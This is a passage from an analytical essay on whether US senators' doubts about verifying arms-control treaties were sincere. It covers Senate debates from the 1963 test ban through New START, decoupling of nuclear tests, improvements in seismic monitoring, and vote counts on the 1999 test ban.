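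He was frank about how little the Americans could see. In 1999 he had objected that the test ban let countries close areas to inspectors. In 2003 he told the Senate about trying to visit a Russian military biology plant at Kirov the previous August. On the morning of the flight, officials told him his plane could not land. He eventually reached Kirov but never got into the plant, and had to rely on what its retired workers told him. "This is not openness or transparency," he said. He had managed to see one vault of stored warheads, which almost no other American had entered. He still urged his colleagues to approve the treaty under debate without amendment.

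Trent Lott of Mississippi, who had scheduled the test ban vote as Republican leader, answered complaints about the Moscow Treaty's brevity by pointing out that START I remained in force. He thought it more important that the treaty approached Russia "as a friend, not as an adversary". Lott said there had to be verification, but he was talking about keeping weapons-grade material locked up, which the treaty didn't cover.

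John Warner of Virginia went furthest, praising the two governments for rejecting a Cold War mentality that had required long negotiations and "detailed verification regimes". He admired the treaty's simplicity and considered its flexibility one of its great strengths. In the same speech, he called Ronald Reagan's motto, "Trust but verify", a magical phrase.

Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had organised the opposition to the test ban and called it "totally unverifiable", voted for the Moscow Treaty, according to the Senate roll call. So did James Inhofe of Oklahoma, another Republican who had voted against the test ban. Two of the firmest opponents from 1999, Jesse Helms and Bob Smith, had left the Senate by then. Biden recalled that Helms used to say the country had never lost a war or won a treaty, an attitude that no monitoring system could have changed.

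### Who asked for verification

Most demands for verification in 2003 came from Democrats. Kucia reported in *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* that several of them strongly criticised the treaty's terms during the debate.

Richard Durbin of Illinois reminded the Senate of a condition it had attached to START I in 1992. The condition required the president, in any further agreement to reduce strategic arms, to seek inspections, data exchanges or other measures for monitoring stored warheads and the plants that made their nuclear material. Durbin proposed that Bush report each year on how he was meeting that requirement. Lugar replied that existing reports covered most of it and that Russia would not yet open its warhead stores. Durbin withdrew the amendment after Lugar and Biden agreed to sign a letter with him.

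John Kerry of Massachusetts called the agreement "as flimsy a treaty as the Senate has ever considered". His amendment, in the Congressional Record for 6 March, would have required the intelligence agencies to estimate every year how well they could monitor Russian compliance, rating their confidence as low, medium or high for each weapon system, much as the Intelligence Committee had done for SALT II. The Senate approved the treaty without this requirement.

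Senators also disagreed about which government had refused verification. James Jeffords of Vermont said that Russia had proposed negotiating a way to track progress towards the 2012 limits and that Bush had turned it down. Jeffords was one of the four Republicans who had voted for the test ban, and had since left the party. Jack Reed of Rhode Island said that the Russians had wanted counting and elimination rules like START's, while the administration wanted the freedom to put warheads back on missiles. Lugar said that American negotiators had met Russian resistance.

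These accounts may all be right, because they concern different weapons. Russia could have been willing to count deployed warheads but not to let Americans inspect stored ones. But if Jeffords and Reed were right, Moscow had offered to help verify the treaty's only limit, and a Republican president refused. The Republicans who had called the test ban unverifiable did not hold up the treaty over verification.

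The Democrats were also inconsistent. In 1999 almost all of them accepted a test ban that nobody could verify down to the smallest explosion. In 2003 Kerry and Durbin complained that the Moscow Treaty had no verification, then voted for it. People who favour limits have a reason to accept a poorly verified treaty if the alternative is no treaty, and Biden opposed even amendments he liked because he feared that Bush would abandon the treaty. Still, members of both parties worried most about verification when the other party's president had negotiated the treaty.

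### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had far stronger verification than the Moscow Treaty. It bans chemical weapons entirely, and its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, when Clinton was president and Republicans held 55 seats. Helms and Kyl were among the leading opponents.

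Critics said that inspectors could not catch a determined cheat, who could make nerve agent in a small, undeclared plant. They also said that inspections would burden American companies, expose their trade secrets and violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Both complaints could be true, since inspectors spend most of their time at sites that governments have declared. But a critic who made both would be hard to satisfy, because more inspections would ease the first concern and worsen the second.

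The conditions that senators negotiated dealt more with limiting intrusive inspections than with detecting violations. If the owner of an American site refused to admit inspectors, officials would need a search warrant. Samples taken in the United States could not go to a foreign laboratory. These conditions protected American firms but weakened the inspections, and other countries could ask for the same treatment.

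The draft resolution contained a much more demanding condition on detection, which would have delayed ratification until the president certified that the treaty was effectively verifiable and that American intelligence was highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations. The Senate removed this condition before the final vote. Democrats had only 45 seats, so removing it required Republican votes.

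Lott was uncommitted until the last day. Clinton won him over with a letter promising to withdraw from the treaty if other members used it to spread chemical weapons technology, and Lott then announced that he would vote yes. Lugar, Warner and Pete Domenici also voted for the treaty. Kyl, Inhofe and Helms voted against it despite the conditions.

### Votes across the treaties

The table compares the five Republicans' votes on treaties with very different verification provisions. It includes New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia that limited deployed warheads and provided for on-site inspections.

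| Treaty and year of Senate vote | President | Verification | Lugar | Warner | Lott | Kyl | Inhofe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | On-site inspections | Yes | Yes | In the House | In the House | In the House |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Clinton (Democrat) | Routine and challenge inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Test ban, 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | Sensor network, and inspections if 30 countries agreed | No | No | No | No | No |
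| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | Bush (Republican) | None of its own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | On-site inspections and data exchanges | Yes | Retired | Retired | No | No |

Lugar also supported both START treaties, which had on-site inspections. He voted for treaties with inspections under presidents of both parties, so party does not explain his record. Warner and Lott each supported a demanding treaty under Clinton, so their opposition to the test ban was not automatic either.

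The president's party predicts every one of Kyl's and Inhofe's votes in the table, but the strength of verification does not, since they opposed the three treaties with inspections and supported the one without them. Two senators and four treaties make a small sample, and a senator may have good reasons for opposing a treaty with excellent inspections. But neither senator's record suggests that inspections would win his support.

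Republicans as a group were less predictable. The Senate approved START II, which cut strategic weapons further, by 87 votes to 4 in January 1996, as Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 619* (1996) records. Democrats held fewer than half the seats, so at least 38 Republicans must have voted yes, even though Clinton was president. But the first President Bush had negotiated the treaty, which made it easier for them to support.

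Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, gave another example of a changed position in the Congressional Record for 6 March 2003. He said that for years the annual defence bills had forbidden the president to cut strategic forces below the START I level of 6,000 warheads. In 1997 Clinton and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, roughly the level in Bush's Moscow Treaty. Congress dropped the restriction in time for Bush's treaty. Lautenberg blamed Republicans for the restriction, although he traced it to the bill for fiscal 1995, which a Democratic Congress had passed.

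Policy had changed as well as the presidency. Helms had held up the test ban partly over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but Bush had since withdrawn the United States from it. Republicans could now support cuts in nuclear weapons without accepting limits on missile defence, and in 2003 Warner praised Bush for ending that link.

### Was the Moscow Treaty a fair comparison?

Supporters of the Moscow Treaty said that Russia was no longer an enemy. This was a serious argument, because the need for verification depends partly on how likely the other side is to cheat. A senator could also use it to justify treating the test ban differently, since that treaty covered China, Iran and North Korea as well as Russia.

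But the Soviet Union had been gone for almost eight years when the Senate rejected the test ban, and American trust in Russia was still incomplete in 2003. The law required the president to certify every year that Russia was committed to the goals of arms control before Nunn-Lugar money could go there. In 2002, the year Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, his administration asked for a waiver because of unresolved concerns about Russian chemical and biological weapons. Some members of Congress wanted to grant it for only one year or not at all. Lugar said the dispute had stopped new projects for more than six months, leaving regiments of SS-18 missiles in Siberia, each missile loaded with ten warheads. Critics of SALT II had feared the same type of missile in 1979, and the Moscow Treaty allowed Russia to keep it.

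START I's inspections were a better but incomplete substitute for verification. They were due to end in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. START I also assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whereas the Moscow Treaty limited the warheads actually deployed. If a hypothetical country removed three warheads from each of 300 missiles that START I counted as carrying six, its deployed warheads would fall from 1,800 to 900, but its START I count would stay at 1,800. This mattered because, according to Biden, about three quarters of the American cuts might come from removing warheads while leaving missiles and bombers in service.

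A senator who had relied on START I's inspections in 2003 should have wanted to replace them when they ended, and New START provided replacements. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, according to Voteview, a year after the old inspections had stopped. Lugar voted for it, consistent with his argument in 2003, while Kyl and Inhofe voted against it. New START allowed fewer inspections a year than START I had, but rejecting it would have left the United States with none. Kyl had other concerns that better inspections would not have settled, including missile defence and money to modernise the nuclear weapons complex.

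The strongest defence of the 2003 vote is that the Moscow Treaty hardly restrained the United States. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Foreign Relations Committee that the administration had decided to cut to the same level whatever Russia did. Biden expected the administration to keep most of the removed warheads in reserve, with some able to return to service within weeks or even days. If Russia cheated, the United States could rebuild its force. But under the test ban, the United States would have had to give up testing while a country that cheated continued.

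A senator can apply one rule to both treaties and reach different answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a senator will accept an expected harm of no more than 5 units, where expected harm is the chance that the other side cheats undetected multiplied by the harm this would do. If undetected cheating on the test ban would do 100 units of harm, the chance of it must be 5 per cent or less for the senator to support it. If cheating on the Moscow Treaty would do only 5 units of harm, the senator could accept that treaty even if undetected cheating were certain. A sincere critic of the test ban could therefore vote for a treaty with no verification at all.

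The vote is also weak evidence of anyone's motives because it was unanimous, with Kerry and Kyl voting the same way. Perhaps 80 per cent of senators with sincere doubts about verification would support such a mild treaty, and 95 per cent of those who used verification as a stand-in for opposing the limits. In that case, a yes vote would lower the probability that a senator was sincere only from 50 to 46 per cent.

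The senators' statements in the debate are more informative than the vote. Lugar remarked that most critics of earlier strategic arms treaties had "objected to the constraints these treaties placed on U.S. forces", while critics of this treaty thought its constraints too weak. Lugar was a Republican who had worked on those earlier treaties for years, so his remark is significant evidence that verification had not been the critics' main complaint.

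Lugar was mostly consistent. He explained what would take the place of verification in the Moscow Treaty, and he supported treaties with inspections whichever party held the White House. In 1999, Lott had given more weight to the reliability of American warheads than to verification, so his later vote contradicts his position less than it seems. Warner is harder to defend, because he treated the lack of a verification regime as an advantage rather than an acceptable drawback.

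Kyl's record is the hardest to reconcile with a strong concern for verification. The Moscow Treaty restricted the United States little, which can explain why he accepted it after calling the test ban unverifiable. That does not explain his vote against New START, which set only a somewhat lower limit and would have brought American inspectors back to Russia. Kyl may have believed everything he said about undetected tests, but he had other objections to the treaties he opposed, and inspections were not enough to win his vote for New START.

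## Did opponents change their minds when verification improved?

Some senators changed their minds, but the leading opponents of the test ban did not. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve the first treaty that let American inspectors onto Soviet missile bases. In 1990, after Moscow accepted new inspections, it unanimously approved two underground-testing treaties that had waited since the 1970s. But relations with Moscow were also improving then, and none of these treaties required the United States to give up much. Monitoring of nuclear tests has improved greatly since the Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, yet the critics who called it unverifiable still oppose it, largely for reasons unrelated to detection.

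### Muffled explosions, 1958–63

In the first episode, the prospects for verification suddenly got worse rather than better. In the summer of 1958, Soviet and Western scientists agreed in Geneva that a network of stations could police a ban on underground tests above about five kilotons. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the test ban talks, reports that two American tests that October produced weaker seismic signals than scientists had expected. The Geneva experts had thought that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be impossible to tell apart from a five-kiloton explosion. American scientists now put the number at 200 to 1,000.

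Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, set out to find further weaknesses in the Geneva system. He deeply distrusted the Soviet Union and believed that new weapons would mainly benefit the West. He asked scientists at Livermore and at RAND, a research organisation, how a violator might escape detection, hoping to persuade Eisenhower's science advisers that the system was inadequate. They suggested exploding a bomb inside a mountain, in a porous container, or in one that would expand. None of these ideas seemed practical. Albert Latter of RAND then calculated that an idea the Geneva experts had dismissed, setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, would work.

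This was decoupling, the method of evasion that critics raised again in 1999. In an ordinary underground test, much of the energy melts and deforms the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside. If the pressure on the wall stays low enough, the rock springs back instead of breaking, and the waves are much weaker. Latter's rule was that the pressure, *p*, should be no more than half the pressure of the rock overhead:

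*p* ≤ ½*ρgh*

Here *ρ* is the density of the rock, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the depth. For salt with a density of 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre at a depth of one kilometre, the limit is about 11 million pascals, or a little over 100 times atmospheric pressure.

The pressure depends on how much energy the bomb releases per cubic metre of cavity, so a bomb ten times as powerful needs ten times the volume. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a one-kiloton explosion at that depth in salt needs a cavity about 50 metres across. Ten kilotons would therefore need a cavity about 108 metres across, and 100 kilotons one about 230 metres across. Teller told an audience in 1960 that a tester could hide 100 kilotons in an inconspicuous hole at a modest cost. Experts now generally agree that decoupling is impractical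 above ten kilotons.

Latter predicted that a cavity could weaken the signal several hundred times. Two nuclear explosions provide most of the evidence on what really happens.

| Explosion | Yield | Cavity | Reduction in signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, Mississippi, 1966 | 0.38 kilotons | Left in salt by a 5.3-kiloton explosion | About 72 times |
| Azgir, Soviet Kazakhstan, 1976 | 8 to 10 kilotons | Left in salt by a 64-kiloton explosion | 12 to 15 times |

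The factor of 70 that Jon Kyl used in the 1999 debate matches the smaller explosion. The Soviet cavity was too small to muffle its explosion completely, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

The physics was correct, whatever Teller's motives. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who took part in the talks, recalled that the people who invented schemes for hiding tests opposed limits on testing. But his *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe* (2005) also called the theory of decoupling, or muffling a test by exploding the bomb in a cavity, "undeniably correct". Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, had told the Geneva experts that a cavity could not muffle a test, but he accepted Latter's argument that it could and presented it to the Soviet scientists himself. They did not dispute the physics, but they asked whether the Americans had political reasons for raising it.

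The government's next steps are better evidence of motives. It began testing whether decoupling worked before it seriously tried to improve detection. In December 1959 scientists set off the first of a series of chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine, when Project Vela, the programme to improve detection, was barely under way. Vela was bigger and more complicated, and it relied on universities that worked slowly. But several policymakers also thought a ban on underground tests would probably be out of the question if decoupling worked, and the Defense Department, which ran Vela, had little enthusiasm for a ban.

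James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, wanted to treat decoupling as a problem to solve. *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, written to his successor, proposed telling Moscow everything about the "Latter Hole" and asking it to agree to nuclear tests of the idea. If the tests confirmed the theory, Washington might have to drop the underground part of the ban. If they didn't, it would have solid evidence for designing a monitoring system. Monitoring had turned out to be more complicated than anyone had thought, but Killian did not believe it was impossible.

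Teller's position sounded conditional. In a speech printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Goal of Peace* (1960), he said that no technical method could police a test ban, but that the United States should search for one openly and be ready to sign a treaty on any kind of test it could reliably check. He also gave reasons to continue testing that did not depend on whether a ban could be verified. He said new tests would produce smaller warheads and more mobile missiles, make it cheaper to deter an attack, and provide battlefield weapons to defend American allies.

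He also said that the United States could stop testing in the atmosphere, even on its own, because it would know whether the Soviets had followed. Yet he testified against the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. One of his main arguments was that the United States needed atmospheric tests to develop missile defences. However, the treaty also covered space, where he had said a country could hide explosions of up to half a megaton.

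The government became more tolerant of uncertainty too. In 1960 Teller called secret testing in space a loophole big enough for "a herd of wild elephants", and American officials treated it as an obstacle to a treaty. But few of them were willing to pay for the system that would have closed the loophole. When the United States signed the 1963 treaty, basic parts of its own system for detecting tests in space were not yet working. The Kennedy administration wanted the treaty enough to accept the remaining possibility of cheating in space.

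The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, so decoupling did not matter and the treaty needed no inspections. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Barry Goldwater and Robert Byrd, who later took opposite sides on SALT II, both voted no. A Senate subcommittee on military preparedness concluded that the treaty would bring "serious, and perhaps formidable, military and technical disadvantages". Kennedy gave eight assurances to win over doubtful senators, only one of which was about detecting tests. The others included a vigorous programme of underground testing, strong weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. Removing the hardest verification problem helped make a treaty possible, but senators also wanted a promise that weapons development would continue.

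### The treaties limiting underground tests

The best evidence that better verification can win votes comes from two treaties that Presidents Nixon and Ford signed in 1974 and 1976. The first, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The second set a similar limit for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for moving earth. The Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990.

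The two governments disagreed about how to judge the size of a test. Seismometers measure the strength of the signal, and analysts estimate the yield from it. Rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than much of the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion produces a stronger signal there. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) explains that a difference of 0.3 on the magnitude scale means a signal twice as strong. If the signal grows in proportion to the yield, an analyst who overlooked a difference of that size would mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for an illegal 300-kiloton one. The Reagan administration said Moscow had probably exceeded the limit.

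In 1988 each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. New protocols signed by the two presidents in June 1990 then allowed each side to send people and instruments to measure the other's larger tests on site. According to the National Academy of Sciences, cooperation under the threshold treaty led the two countries to a shared understanding of how magnitude relates to yield. In September 1990 the Senate approved both treaties by 98 votes to 0.

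Baker Spring, a Heritage Foundation analyst who campaigned against the comprehensive ban, attributed the long delay to concerns about verification, which "were not allayed until the addition of verification protocols" (*The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, 1999). His account is useful because he had no interest in making arms control look easy. The protocols resolved a specific complaint, and no senator voted against ratification.

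The thaw in the Cold War makes this result weaker evidence that better verification changed senators' minds. The Berlin Wall had fallen ten months before the vote, and Germany was about to reunite. The thaw made senators less afraid of Soviet cheating, and it also made the protocols possible, because Moscow would probably not have allowed American instruments at its test site in 1980. The Senate never considered the protocols without the thaw, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

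Ratification also changed little in practice. Both countries already considered themselves bound to stay below 150 kilotons, and the limit had not prevented them from developing new warheads, so a senator who wanted the laboratories to keep testing could vote for these treaties without giving up anything.

Some opponents of a comprehensive test ban had a reason to prefer the threshold treaties. The Reagan administration questioned whether a comprehensive ban was wise and ended the talks on one in 1982. Improving the two threshold treaties, which allowed large explosions, was a way to pursue some arms control without returning to those talks.

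The unanimous vote is therefore good evidence that doubts about measuring Soviet tests were sincere and that on-site measurement relieved them. Because the treaties allowed the United States to keep testing, the vote does not show that anyone who wanted testing to continue changed their mind.

### Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty

In a 1985 study for SIPRI, Allan Krass wondered how enthusiastically the United States would embrace on-site inspection if Moscow suddenly agreed to it. He got an answer two years later, during negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had called for short-notice inspections of places where it suspected the Soviets of hiding missiles.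 Once Gorbachev's government accepted intrusive inspection, Washington scaled back this demand because American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to their sites.

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) outlines the system the two countries adopted. Inspectors could visit the missile bases and support facilities that each government had listed, and the places where each side destroyed its missiles. Each country could also keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. Neither could search unlisted sites.

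This retreat suggests that the original demand was partly a negotiating posture, as Krass had suspected. But there was also a technical reason to ask for less. Earlier proposals would have let each country keep 100 warheads on longer-range missiles. In July 1987, just as the United States was becoming less willing to open its own sites, Moscow agreed to eliminate those missiles altogether. A complete ban is easier to verify than a ceiling, because one photograph of a missile after the deadline for destroying them would prove a violation, while inspectors enforcing a ceiling would have to count missiles.

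In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Inspections clearly helped, since critics of SALT II had said the Soviets would never allow them. It also helped that Reagan was a Republican whose hostility to earlier agreements protected him from the charge of being soft on Moscow, and that the Soviets had to destroy more than 1,800 missiles, about twice as many as the United States.

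The five senators who voted against the INF Treaty were the Republicans Jesse Helms, Steven Symms, Malcolm Wallop and Gordon Humphrey and the Democrat Ernest Hollings. Helms and Symms had also opposed Reagan's decision to observe SALT II. Helms complained that the treaty destroyed missiles but let each country keep the nuclear warheads. Opponents also warned that it would leave Western Europe facing larger Soviet conventional forces, and said that Moscow had broken earlier agreements. Wider inspections could have eased the worry about Soviet cheating, but not the other two. Critics fairly objected that inspectors could not search unlisted sites, but the U.S. government had helped to keep that power out of the treaty.

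Better detection did not resolve a later violation involving missiles of this type. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States, relying on its own intelligence, publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, and Russia accused it in return. The joint commission could not settle the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues argue that compliance disputes become harder to resolve once governments make them public, because each side's position hardens.

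### What seismologists could detect after 1999

The test ban provides the longest comparison, because the treaty has stayed the same while monitoring has improved. After the Senate rejected the treaty, Clinton asked John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to examine the senators' concerns. His report, released in January 2001, recommended that the United States help build the treaty's monitoring network, keep its moratorium on testing, and ratify the treaty on condition that the Senate and the administration review its value every ten years. The reviews would partly address the concerns of senators who disliked a permanent commitment.

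In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences found that networks could detect unconcealed tests "significantly better than has commonly been believed". Part of its evidence came from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Western seismologists had documented most of the explosions there from far away. After the Soviet Union broke up, they obtained recordings from stations in Central Asia and found 26 more, most of them below one kiloton. Critics could fairly reply that distant stations had missed these tests, but the closer stations that found them were the kind that the treaty's network was adding.

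The National Research Council updated the assessment in 2012 and found that monitoring had become better than experts predicted in 1999. The treaty's network could now detect unmuffled tests well below one kiloton anywhere in the world. In Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, even a fully muffled ("decoupled") test would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection to 10 per cent. That estimate covers only the treaty's network and other open sources, and American intelligence could do better.

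Verification improved most against decoupling, the method critics feared most, in which a tester muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. For a one-kiloton explosion, decoupling weakens seismic waves about 70 times at low frequencies, but only 30 times at 15 cycles a second and ten times at 25. High-frequency waves fade over long distances, but modern stations closer to a test can often record them up to about 20 cycles a second. Suitable sites are also scarce. The National Research Council's seismologists found no known salt deposits in North Korea where a suitable cavity could be dug, and no thick enough salt at the Russian or Chinese test sites. Soviet explosions in salt left eight cavities that could fully muffle a one-kiloton test, but all are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, beyond Russia's control.

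The study accepted that even with better verification, Russia and China could probably hide some small tests and might learn something useful from them. But it judged that neither could deploy a new type of strategic weapon outside its past experience without several tests of more than one kiloton, which the United States would probably detect. Harold Brown had made the same argument for SALT II, when monitoring instruments were less capable.

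The study also addressed the main complaint of 1999, that American warheads might be unreliable without testing. It found that the stewardship programme had been more successful than expected, and that the country could maintain its weapons without nuclear tests if it kept paying for the necessary staff and equipment.

North Korea tested the network in practice. The yields below are outside estimates, which vary widely.

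| North Korean test | Seismic magnitude | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Less than 1 kiloton |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | A few kilotons |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | Roughly 10 kilotons |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | Roughly 10 kilotons |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 15 to 25 kilotons |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 100 to 250 kilotons |

The test ban treaty's monitoring network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, including the first in 2006, when many of its stations were unfinished. In 1999 Senator Jon Kyl had said that the United States could not confidently detect and identify a test of one kiloton or less. The 2006 explosion was smaller than that. But North Korea announced its tests, so they show how sensitive the network is, not how well it would catch a country trying to hide one.

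### Whether the critics moved

A few prominent Republicans were open to changing their position. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, said in 2009 that his party's senators might have been right to vote against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 but would be right to vote for it now. Shultz was not a senator, and the Senate has not voted on the treaty again, so nobody knows how many senators would agree with him.

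The Heritage Foundation did not change its position, and its main arguments were never about detection. Before the 1999 vote, Spring called the treaty unverifiable and unenforceable, but wrote that its "most important flaw" was that it would put the United States on an irreversible path to nuclear disarmament. Without tests, he argued, doubts about ageing warheads would eventually force the country to withdraw them all.

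The Heritage Foundation's 2001 reply to Shalikashvili opened by calling the treaty unverifiable, but none of its eight reasons for ignoring his report concerned detecting cheating. They were all about American weapons, including the need to test old warheads, design new ones and fit them to new missiles. The reply also quoted Kyl's complaint that the report "recycles the same flawed arguments" that the Senate had rejected.

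Ten years later, with most of the network built, Spring wrote in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2011) that "nothing has changed" to make the treaty more acceptable. He still called it unverifiable, but for a narrower reason than a general inability to detect tests. The treaty banned explosions of every size without defining what counted as one, and the network could not be sure of detecting extremely small explosions. Ellen Tauscher, the State Department official campaigning for the treaty, conceded that a country might carry out a test too small to detect, though she considered this far-fetched.

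Spring was right that no seismic network can verify a ban down to zero. No improvement could therefore have satisfied him unless he accepted Brown's standard, which requires detecting only cheating that matters militarily. As detection improves, critics can still truthfully object that smaller tests would be missed.

The Heritage Foundation has also misread the 2012 study. Its *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* cites the study as saying that the smallest test the network can detect is "below a few kilotons worldwide", and at most a few hundred tons in well-monitored places. Those figures are the study's estimates of the largest tests that someone could credibly hide by decoupling or by disguising them as mining explosions. For tests that nobody tries to hide, the study put the detection threshold well below one kiloton everywhere.

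Other critics shifted the argument towards strategy. Paul Robinson, the former Sandia director who had warned in 1999 about secret low-yield tests, discussed the 2012 study at a Heritage event. The published version, Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, covers broader strategic questions as well as the technical ones. According to its summary, the study had not convinced everyone to reopen the issue in Congress. Kyl wrote a 2009 newspaper article titled "Why We Need to Test Nuclear Weapons". Anyone who thinks testing is necessary has a reason to reject a ban, however well it can be verified.

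These critics may have sincerely doubted verification and also had other reasons that were enough on their own for them to object. But if detection had been the main obstacle for Kyl or Heritage, its improvement since 1999 should have led them at least to say how much more improvement would be enough.

### Paying for the network

Critics' attitudes to the monitoring system help show whether their doubts are sincere, because a person worried about secret tests should want more sensors whether or not the treaty is in force. On the whole, critics have supported the sensors and opposed the treaty organisation. In 2001 the Heritage Foundation said that the United States should not help to build the network under a treaty the Senate had rejected. It objected on constitutional grounds that paying for parts of an unratified treaty would bypass the Senate. It proposed building similar stations as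 a national project or negotiating a separate treaty on monitoring.

The same year, George W. Bush's administration kept paying for the network but stopped funding the organisation's preparations for on-site inspections. The cut did not address the complaint, made by Richard Lugar and other Republicans in 1999, that the treaty made inspections too hard to obtain.

In 2017 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Joe Wilson of South Carolina, both Republicans, introduced bills to end American funding for the treaty organisation, except for its monitoring network. That exception is consistent with a sincere interest in detecting foreign tests and opposition to any commitment not to test. The National Academy of Sciences had warned in 2002 that losing access to the network's data over unpaid dues would set back American monitoring, because the network can include stations in countries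 that would not accept American ones.

### Accusations against Russia and China

The most recent accusations concern tests near or below the smallest size the monitoring network can detect. In 2019 Robert Ashley, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia was probably not observing the testing moratorium in line with the American "zero-yield" standard. In October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would begin testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and then said that Russia and China were testing in secret.

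In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide such activity. China denied it. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, said the network had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear explosion at that time. The organisation later said it had recorded two very small seismic events that day, too weak to establish their cause from those data alone.

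If the accusation is true, it supports the critics' claim that a capable country can hide a small test from the international network. But it also means that American intelligence found the test, which weakens the claim that such cheating would go unnoticed. If the accusation is false or the evidence is ambiguous, an inspection near the site would be the obvious way to find out. The National Research Council judged that inspectors would probably find evidence of any explosion above about 100 tons if they knew roughly where to look and the host country did not obstruct them.

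No one can request such an inspection until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by China and several other countries as well as the United States. But Trump responded to suspected Russian and Chinese tests by announcing American ones, which the treaty would forbid even if inspectors could go anywhere.

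## How many Senate votes could better verification have moved?

Better verification might have moved enough votes to pass SALT II, but probably not enough to save the test ban treaty. The 1979 count was so close that four or five undecided senators could have decided the outcome. In 1999 the treaty needed 18 more Republican votes, and most of its leading opponents worried mainly about American warheads. Studies of Senate votes show that ideology and party predict opposition to arms treaties, but they cannot show whether the senators who called a treaty unverifiable meant it.

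### When verification can decide a vote

With all 100 senators voting, 34 can block a treaty. Let *F* be the number of firm opponents, whom no monitoring would satisfy, and *C* the number of conditional opponents. Better verification changes the result only if

*F* ≤ 33 and *F* + *C* ≥ 34

Better monitoring can change the outcome only if at least 34 senators oppose the treaty as it stands, but fewer than 34 would still oppose it with perfect monitoring.

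A roll call records only the total, *F* + *C*. The best evidence for *F* comes from the private head counts that campaigners make before a vote. These counts are probably more reliable than public predictions because campaigners need accurate numbers. However, a senator who promises a colleague to vote no may still be open to persuasion.

### The test ban count

Jon Kyl's group canvassed Republican senators through the spring and summer of 1999. *The Right Thing for Our Country*, a contemporary Washington Examiner article sympathetic to the treaty's opponents, gives a total of 44 for the end of September. *The United States and the CTBT*, a later paper by Dunlop and du Preez in favour of ratification, gives 42.

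| Date in 1999 | Known opponents | Most votes the treaty could win without them | Opponents who would have had to change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | About 30 | 70 | None |
| Early September | 34 | 66 | 1 |
| End of September | 42 or 44 | 58 or 56 | 9 or 11 |
| 13 October, the vote | 51 | 49 | 18 |

The third column counts every other senator as a yes vote, including Robert Byrd, who actually voted "present". Even on that generous assumption, the treaty could have passed only if at least nine of the 42 pledged opponents were conditional.

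Jesse Helms, who led the opposition with Kyl, expected some senators to give in to White House pressure, as they had over the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. In early September the opponents already had the 34 votes they needed, but he and Trent Lott wanted 40 before they would allow a debate. The cushion of six suggests he thought about that many might defect, fewer than the nine the treaty needed. But he was guessing how senators would behave in a short, rushed debate, and a longer one might have moved more of them.

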